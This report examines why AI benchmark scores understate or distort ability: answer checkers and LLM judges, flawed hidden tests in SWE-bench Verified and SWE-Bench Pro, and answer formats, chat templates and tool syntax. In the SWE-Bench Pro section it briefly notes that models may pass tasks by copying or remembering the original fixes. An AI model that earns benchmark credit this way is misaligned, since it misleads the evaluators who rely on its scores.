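A formula can be written in many more ways than a whole number can. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four corners out of n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The checker rejected the model's answer even though the two expressions are equal. Harder problems more often have answers that can be written in many ways. The simplest checker's recall was 0.92 on MATH, a collection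 of competition problems, and 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four collections.

A model's score depends on the form of the answers as well as the difficulty of the problems. When Hugging Face replaced its MATH-Hard checker, scores rose most in algebra and prealgebra, by 8.3 and 6.9 points. Prealgebra is the most elementary of the seven topics, but its answers, like those in algebra, are often sets or matrices, which the old checker could not handle.

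Checkers' recall also falls as models improve. Huang and colleagues found lower recall for their two reasoning models than for two weaker models, because the stronger models solved complex problems whose answers were hard to check. Weak models rarely solve such problems, so the checker's fault rarely affects their scores.

Even if a checker's recall were the same for every model, a strong model would lose more points because it gives more correct answers. If a checker accepts 93% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a model that solves half the problems scores 46.5%, and checker errors account for about 7% of its failures. That share rises to 57% for a model that solves 95% of the problems, which scores 88.4%.

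### Why two laboratories can report different scores

Two laboratories can give a model the same questions and get the same answers, yet report different scores because their checkers differ. Hugging Face noticed its MATH-Hard problem when Qwen models scored far below what their developer, Alibaba, had published.

In February 2025 Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with a new checker, Math-Verify. The models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled theirs. Many models rose 200 places or more in the ranking.

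Hugging Face developed Math-Verify itself and did not report how many of the newly accepted answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues included Math-Verify among their three checkers and measured precision of about 0.99 or higher on mathematics, which suggests that most of the gains were real. Some of the gains came from ignoring the required closing sentence, so they reflect a decision to test mathematics without testing whether a model follows format instructions.

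The leaderboard's staff had repaired the same test before. In the forum thread *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, a user, MaziyarPanahi, asked why a displayed score differed from the stored results. A staff member explained that Meta had helped them find an earlier fault in the test. The staff had then extracted the answers again from the models' existing outputs and recalculated the averages, which changed the scores.

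Scores from the same checker may not be comparable if its settings differ. Two of Xin's four configurations were settings of Math-Verify, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. One setting accepted every answer in scientific notation and the other accepted none. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that changing only the answer extraction method can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. Xin recommends that researchers publish the checker's name, version and extraction settings with each score, which they rarely do.

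### Language models as graders

Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. It typically reads the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. A judge can use context in ways that fixed rules cannot. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a question asked for an angle, the reference answer was π/4 and the tested model answered 45°. The rule-based checker rejected the answer, but a small language model converted the units and accepted it.

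Huang and colleagues also combined the two methods by having a rule-based checker mark every answer and a language model review only the rejections. With a small model that its developers had trained for grading, average recall on the four mathematics collections rose from 93% to 99%, while average precision stayed at about 99%. Running the rule-based checker first helps because a small model can misgrade easy cases. One with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had a recall of only 72% to 78% when it graded every answer, well below that of the rule-based checker.

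Language model judges also accept wrong answers, which careful rules seldom do. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another model grader they describe accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges even accept an output containing only a stray symbol, though this error matters more for scores that are too high.

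The MATH-500 figures show how a single judge can score a weak model too high and a strong one too low. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a model that solves 80% of the problems would score about 74%, and one that solves 20% would score about 44%. The measured gap would be about 30 points, half the real gap of 60. Scores would be too low for any model that solves more than about 67% of the problems, and too high for any model below that.

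### When the tested model is stronger than its judge

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a judge cannot follow the mathematics it is grading. The study used Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Its creators had trained a language model, Omni-Judge, to grade the answers. Ballon and colleagues set aside 247 problems that did not suit this kind of grading, such as requests for a proof. Five leading models of late 2025 answered the other 4,181, and both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

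| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first when the judge changed. GPT-5 gained only about one point, while three models from other developers gained more than four, so GPT-5 mini does not seem to have favoured GPT-5, even though OpenAI made both.

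To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. With dataset errors excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mostly because it could not tell whether two expressions were equal.

Some of Omni-Judge's mistakes were elementary, such as not treating 1/2 + √93/6 as equal to (3 + √93)/6. Others involved harder mathematics. For one problem, the reference answer was a sum over i from 1 to n, in which each term is the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. GPT-5 simplified the sum to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 3, the terms are 1, 2 and 1, and both the sum and GPT-5's formula give 4. The two mathematicians, with help from several AI models, confirmed that the formulas always agree. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it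 looked different from the reference, so GPT-5 lost the point.

The 96.4% covers only answers on which the judges disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Some of the mistakes were also false positives. The judges disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but its two scores differ by only about one point, or some 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have been stricter on about 191 answers and more lenient on about 147. It therefore probably made many mistakes in each direction, which nearly cancelled out in GPT-5's score.

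For other models, the differences between the judges did not cancel out. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher. On the easiest quarter, the judges' scores differed by at most 3.3 points for any model. A weak judge can therefore hide real progress on the problems that best separate strong models, but it doesn't lower every model's score.

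A better judge does not correct a wrong reference answer, and may apply it more faithfully. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs. GPT-5 described an infinite family that also includes m = 9 and n = 2, a valid pair because mn − 1 = 17 divides m² + n² = 85. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the reference answer, marked the response wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for a mistaken reason.

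Both judges also did badly on the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside. In 28 cases GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not solve a problem because a picture or other information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for an estimate and included a formula for awarding partial credit. GPT-5's estimate would have earned about 18 of 25 points in the contest, but Omni-Judge compared it with the exact value and gave it no credit.

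## Coding tasks whose hidden tests reject working code

Evaluators usually test programming ability by running a model's code and checking what it does, rather than comparing it with a reference answer. The same problem can have very different solutions, and a fair test accepts any that work. But SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, use tests that developers of real software projects wrote to check one particular solution.

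### How a bug report becomes a test item

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark consisting of real fixes to open-source software. Users report bugs in public notes called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve it.

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

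The model receives the issue text and the code from before the original repair. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. Those that failed before the original repair should show whether the model has fixed the bug, and those that already passed should show whether it has broken anything else. The patch must pass them all.

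The tests may depend on names, return values and the wording of error messages that the original developer chose, sometimes after a discussion that the model cannot read. Even a model that improves the code can therefore fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the organisation runs the benchmark, explains that a model might sensibly rename a method and update the tests to match. The grader uses the project's own tests, which call the method by its old name, so Epoch AI tells models not to modify tests.

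Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and tried to exclude tasks whose tests used functions or classes that the original fix introduced, because a human developer could hardly guess their names. They searched the test records for two errors that Python reports when a name doesn't exist. The search missed some of these tasks, and it could not detect tests that required a particular message or return value.

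OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether this was intended. The developers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning that it is obsolete. The warning must match the developers' exact words, including the version numbers in which the setting became obsolete and would be removed, but the user's report doesn't mention a warning.

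OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reading each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Altogether, OpenAI filtered out 68.3%. One reviewer's objection was enough to exclude a task, so these figures probably overstate the share of unusable tasks. From those that passed, OpenAI chose the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

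With openly available scaffolds, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at most 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that impossible tasks had lowered the original scores.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

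The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests were too strict and enforced details of one implementation. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked functions that the description didn't ask for. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

One of the strict tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for a related program that draws software diagrams to read type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made this change wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python reports an error while loading the test file and runs none of its tests, so the diagrams are never checked.

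The tests for the sympy problem are too broad. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function nthroot_mod is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For instance, when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function did not return it.

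The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark's description includes only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, and at least one model has passed most of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a later model, scored 95.5%, according to R&D World (2026), which compiled scores from the developers' own documents. It therefore failed only 22 or 23 problems, so even if all of those were flawed, it passed about 60 of the 82. Had the flawed problems been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the sound problems.

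OpenAI had described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some were evidently only difficult. A reader on the forum Hacker News noticed that the audit's figures were inconsistent with the newest scores. In the same thread, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, said that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9% but that models below that level still had room to improve. He did not address the claim that the tests reject correct work. A model may reach a high score by knowing details that the problem descriptions leave out.

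The 59.4% also can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. The 16% estimate assumes that the 362 unaudited problems are sound. Some of them may have strict tests too, but o3 solved them consistently, so those tests probably lower strong models' scores only slightly.

Epoch AI had earlier made a lower estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 problems that none of the five leading submissions had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to the other problems that few or no submissions had solved, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty.

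The two reviews differ partly because fairness is a matter of judgement. In one problem, the issue described a bug with negative hours, but the tests also checked negative minutes. Brand and Denain called the problem invalid because they wanted an upper estimate of how many problems were invalid, but a careful programmer might well have fixed both bugs. OpenAI also had more people read each problem, which gave it more chances to find a flaw.

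### What happened when researchers loosened the tests

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tested the claim on patches that models had already written. They first had two language models read each problem's description and hidden tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a problem only if both models answered no. On problems that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

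It flagged 117 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In one of them, a date selector in the web framework Django crashed when someone entered a very large year. The issue requires only that the selector not crash, but the hidden test also requires the function to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the date as entered, as the selector already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

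The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the others. Flagged problems might be harder, which could explain the gap, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests wherever they required something the description didn't specify. They checked that the original faulty code still failed the loosened tests, and that the developers' fix and previously passing patches still passed. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the bug itself, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

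If all of those patches deserved credit, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 problems, with a median gain of 45 problems, or 9 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because a looser test can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those problems passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five problems. In four of these, the patches they inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably incomplete in the same way.

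Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges and also did all the loosening, so the two steps are not fully independent. It could loosen a test too much without anyone noticing. Still, when Aggarwal and Hu withheld the judges' comments and let the model decide whether a test needed loosening, it did not loosen the tests of any of the 79 unflagged problems. It loosened the tests of 82 of the 108 flagged problems that had patches to regrade, and 49% of the patches passed.

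### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed around longer programming jobs. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects. People wrote a description for each task, with a list of requirements and the names of any new functions that other code would call. These details should have prevented failures like the one in pylint.

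OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It had audited the public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some broken ones.

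OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The first three produce false negatives, and the fourth produces false positives.

In one of the misleading tasks, the model has to write code that turns entries in a book's table of contents into lines of text. The description specifies the spacing character by character, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the description exactly therefore fails.

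OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark. According to R&D World, its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, against 80.3% for Mythos 5. The Stack reports that OpenAI announced the audit as it released a new model. But researchers with no such interest found similar problems. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) for overly strict tests alone, although they could not measure how often their method wrongly flags sound tasks on this benchmark. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which required reliable tests for a different experiment, kept only 461 of the 731 after a language model checked their quality, though this check also excluded tasks with weak tests.

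### How models pass broken tasks

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, Mythos 5 must have passed some of them to score 80.3%. It passed about 587 of the 731 tasks and failed the other 144. Even if all 144 were broken, it passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count of 200, or 105 by the higher count of 249.

Some of these passes come from weak tests that accept wrong solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

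But SWE-Bench Pro has too few tasks with weak tests to explain all of Mythos 5's passes on broken tasks. The agent-assisted review attributed about 30 broken tasks to weak tests, and the engineers most often chose this label for about 69. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 broken tasks with some other fault by the review's count, or 36 by the engineers' count.

On many of these tasks, a model can meet an unstated requirement. It may infer the requirement from similar code in the project, or happen to make the same choice as the original developer. Aggarwal and Hu found four problems in SWE-bench Verified whose tests required unstated details, such as an exact error message or a certain order of items in a list, but nearly all the leading submissions passed them. A model may also copy the original fix from the project's history or remember it from training data.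 GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered a fix when it correctly connected an unmentioned Django setting with version 4.1.

Most strict tests don't make a task impossible, so they lower r, the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, in the formula from the first section. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that accept 60% of correct solutions, and the other tasks are sound. A perfect programmer would score 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, which is 12 points too low but well above the 70% they would score if the flawed tasks were impossible.

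Strict tests lower some models' scores more than others because r depends on how closely a model's choices resemble those of the original developers. Two equally capable models can get different scores if one has seen more of the project's later code. If every submission in Aggarwal and Hu's study received credit for the patches that passed the loosened tests, 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places.

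### The makers' revision of SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI published a revised benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. They used AI agents to look for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the results.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
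| Tests require something the description leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks in the table are 66% of the benchmark, but the share of old results that were wrong may be smaller. For 223 of the tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often so that the grader would run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. Many of those tasks may have been graded correctly before. Unstated or contradictory requirements affected 156 tasks, and weak tests affected another 34. Together these make 190, close to the 200 that OpenAI's agent-assisted review found, although the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

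When a test required something unstated, Dan and colleagues added the requirement to the task description rather than loosen the test. A second engineer who had not seen the original solution then had to write code that passed. If stating the requirement would have given the solution away, they removed the task.

In one task, models had to extend a security scanner to list the applications on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, models reported the name of its folder, "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". None of the model configurations tested on the old version solved the task, but all five systems shown in the comparison solved it once the description said to drop the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues followed up 27 tasks with repaired descriptions and found that every configuration had failed 18 of them before the repair.

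The grading software had also rejected good patches. Some tasks required a change to a data file that the hidden tests changed too. When the old grader couldn't apply its own changes on top of the model's, it marked the model's run as a failure. This happened in 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The new grader restores the file before applying its changes, and no runs by either model failed for this reason.

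On the 642 tasks that remain, 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. Opus 5 had the highest score, failing four tasks. Every task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure how much the old faults lowered scores, because the two scores belong to different models and the revised descriptions contain more information. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access during the test, which stopped models from looking up the original fixes but not from remembering them.

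The engineers did not write new tests, so the revision removed nearly all the tasks with weak ones. Stricter tests can have the opposite fault of rejecting working code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding tests to SWE-bench problems to catch wrong patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the method's developers inspected all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the original fix. They had to revise or remove those tests.

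## Answer formats and prompt layouts that hide ability

An evaluation usually requires answers in a particular form, such as a single letter, a tool call, or JSON (a text format with named fields that programs can read). This requirement can lower a score through two terms in the formula from the first section. The model may solve the problem but write an answer that the evaluation cannot read, which lowers r, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The requirement may also make the model reason worse and fail to reach the answer, which lowers p, the model's success rate.

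Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long a train takes to travel 90 km at 120 km/h, and the right option is C, 45 minutes. A model writes, "A train at this speed covers 2 km a minute, so the answer is C." A grader that reads for meaning marks this right. A program that takes the first single capital letter as the answer records A, and a program that requires JSON finds none, so both mark the correct answer wrong.

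The evaluator can correct both errors by regrading the saved output. But if the instructions had allowed only a letter, the model might have guessed without doing the calculation. Regrading can't recover an answer that the model never worked out, so the evaluator would have to run the question again in another format.

### Scoring by the probability of a letter

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. Some evaluators score multiple-choice questions without letting the model write anything. They compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the response and record the most probable letter as the model's answer. This takes only one step of computation, and researchers still use it, for example in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of models' preferences for certain options.

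The method works only if the model is about to write its chosen letter. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of beginning its answer with "I", as in "I believe the answer is C", a 6% chance of beginning with "A" and a 2% chance of beginning with "C". The program ignores "I" because it is not an option, and records A.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested a simple remedy. They began the model's response with words such as "my answer is:", so that a letter would naturally come next. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original method had made the model look little better than guessing. The other seven models gained between 0.2 and 6.5 points.

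Because the error varies so much between models, it can distort comparisons. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Mistral-7B led Gemma-7B on MMLU by 23 points when scored by letter probabilities (53.2% to 30.2%), but by less than 3 when scored by written answers (53.6% to 50.8%). *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that telling the model to start with a letter does not reliably solve the problem. Some models may not have this problem. *MORABLES* (2025) found no significant difference between the two methods for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, though on only 100 questions.

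### Wording and layout

Letter probabilities also affected early research on how sensitive models are to prompt layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of a fixed layout could change which model scored higher.

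Most of these results came from ranking the allowed answers by probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the sensitivity would remain if a judge read the answers for meaning. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 differently worded prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under letter-probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point and the average was 90%. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 is probably meant.)

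Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On MATH, where the rule-based checker could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was already 0.96, and the judge barely changed it. This suggests that poor scoring methods, rather than the lack of a language model judge, caused much of the apparent sensitivity.

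The comparison changed more than the scoring, because letter-probability scoring made the models choose an option immediately, while the judge read written responses in which they could reason first. Stable averages also hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 73% of the questions the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 52%, so on nearly half of those questions the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others.

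Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often four families of open models kept the same answer when the prompt changed. On factual questions, an average of 94% of the answers to reworded prompts matched the model's most common answer. The figure was 87% when the layout changed and 49% when the order of the options changed. The 49% figure may be too low. The method section describes converting substitute labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options it mentions only keeping track of the correct answer. If the researchers compared letters without converting them, a model that always chose the same option text would have looked inconsistent.

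### The wrong chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A chat template is the set of rules for formatting a new conversation this way. If the evaluation software applies the template wrongly, the model receives text in a format it rarely saw in training.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. vLLM is a program for running open models, and one of its users tested it with Kimi K2 on 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. On the servers of Moonshot AI, the model's developer, Kimi K2 had made 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM it made 218. The software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. The software had also converted empty messages into stray fragments of code. And when the model did make a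 call, the parser (the program that reads it) sometimes rejected it over a small error in its label, such as "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, mostly because the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by blocking the names of unavailable tools. These figures count well-formed calls rather than completed tasks, but an agent can't complete a task that needs a tool call if it can't make a valid one. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, model faults and parser faults look the same in the final response, so an evaluator may not notice the cause.

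Standard evaluation software can also fit a model badly. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in a widely used toolkit. The toolkit starts the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", which prevents Qwen 3 from reasoning in a special section before its answer, as it learned to do. But the official template doesn't always give the highest score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered the accuracy of all six models on a sample of 200 mathematics questions, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports occasional similar cases. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to test it with and without the template.

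### When the format makes reasoning worse

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in a set format. Ten models answered in free text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tests covered mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Except on the writing tests, the researchers gave credit for correct answers even if they were in the wrong format.

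The six open models averaged 61.5% on the three reasoning tests when they answered in free text. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%. When software also blocked every token that would break the format, accuracy fell to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format.

Lee and colleagues also separated marking errors from worse reasoning. On the mathematics test, the average loss was 10.1 points when a rule-based checker marked the answers and 6.6 points when a language model did. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from marking errors, such as the checker rejecting the correct answer "10%" because the reference answer was 10.

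Most of the remaining loss disappeared when the model could reason first. In one variant, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden section before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11. Formatted answers tended to be shorter than free ones, and models most often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the format greatly changed the answer's length.

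In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested how much room different formats leave for reasoning by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same 100 hard competition problems under four conditions.

| Required form | Correct answers | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON form | 34% | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

The detailed form had fields for restating the problem, estimating its difficulty, listing every value and checking every step. In the last condition, the model had to submit its answer through a tool, and in practice it wrote no reasoning before the call. When Fan made the tool optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%. When the model could reason in one round and call the tool in the next, it scored 59%. An evaluator who tried only the forced call would have concluded that the model could solve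 one problem in ten.

GPT-4o-mini scored 58% with a short JSON form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and 59% with free text in the same set of runs, so JSON itself was not the main cause of the lower scores. When the form had only an answer field, the larger GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17%.

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while in Fan's tests the detailed form lowered its score from 88.7% to 52.5%. But Fan had limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and nearly half of Haiku's formatted answers reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, it scored 84%. Fan reports that the grading program always extracted an answer, but it fell back on the last number in the text, so it would usually have found a number even in an unfinished solution.

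### Which models lose little, and where structure helps

Three newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study, Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between one and three points on average when asked to answer in a specific format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost about five. Formats that a model's developer did not prepare it for can still lower its scores. GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on the mathematics test when software enforced JSON, but it lost 59 points when software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

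Fan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the hard problems in every format, and argues that strong models have enough spare capacity to handle a format without neglecting the problem. But Haiku matched Sonnet in free text and still lost much of its accuracy when it had to follow a format, so free-text accuracy alone does not measure this capacity. Fan points instead to solution length, since Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665 on problems that both models solved.

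In a later repeat, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% with the detailed form, down from 93%. Fan blames a change in Anthropic's service, but Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed the same, so its resistance to this form may be less reliable than the main results suggest. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The difference of seven problems could be chance.

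Structured answer formats can also raise scores, so free text can understate a model's ability too. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON, and the free-text errors they inspected were mostly real reasoning mistakes. In free text, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B gave up on 16% of the puzzles and guessed without reasoning. Requiring a reasoning field prevented this. In Fan's study, a JSON form that asked for an analysis of each option raised Haiku's score by 15 points on law questions but lowered it by 13 on physics.

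### Tools with unfamiliar syntax

An agent has to use the right names and layout for each tool call. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tests the effect of this requirement by scoring the same attempts twice, once with malformed calls rejected and once with each call carried out as the model evidently meant it. The effect was largest when the researchers merged several tools into one, because many models kept using the old tools' names. Carrying out those calls raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 15. In other variants, rejecting a bad call and letting the model try again worked better, by up to 13 points.

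Renaming tools can also help. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) renamed tools to fit what a model had learned in training, for example changing "get_weather_info" to "get_weather_forecast". Scores rose, but less for larger models.

Coding agents use different tools to edit files. OpenAI's Codex uses its own patch format, while many other agents ask the model to copy the old text exactly and supply a replacement. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) tested 16 models with three editing tools on 180 small bugs. With the Codex format, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with that format and 68.3% with one that gives each line a short tag, so the model can refer to a line without copying it.

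The developer had invented the tagged format, and all the bugs were simple changes to JavaScript files, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work. But other toolmakers also adapt their software to the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agent Aider has 13 edit formats and chooses one to suit each model.

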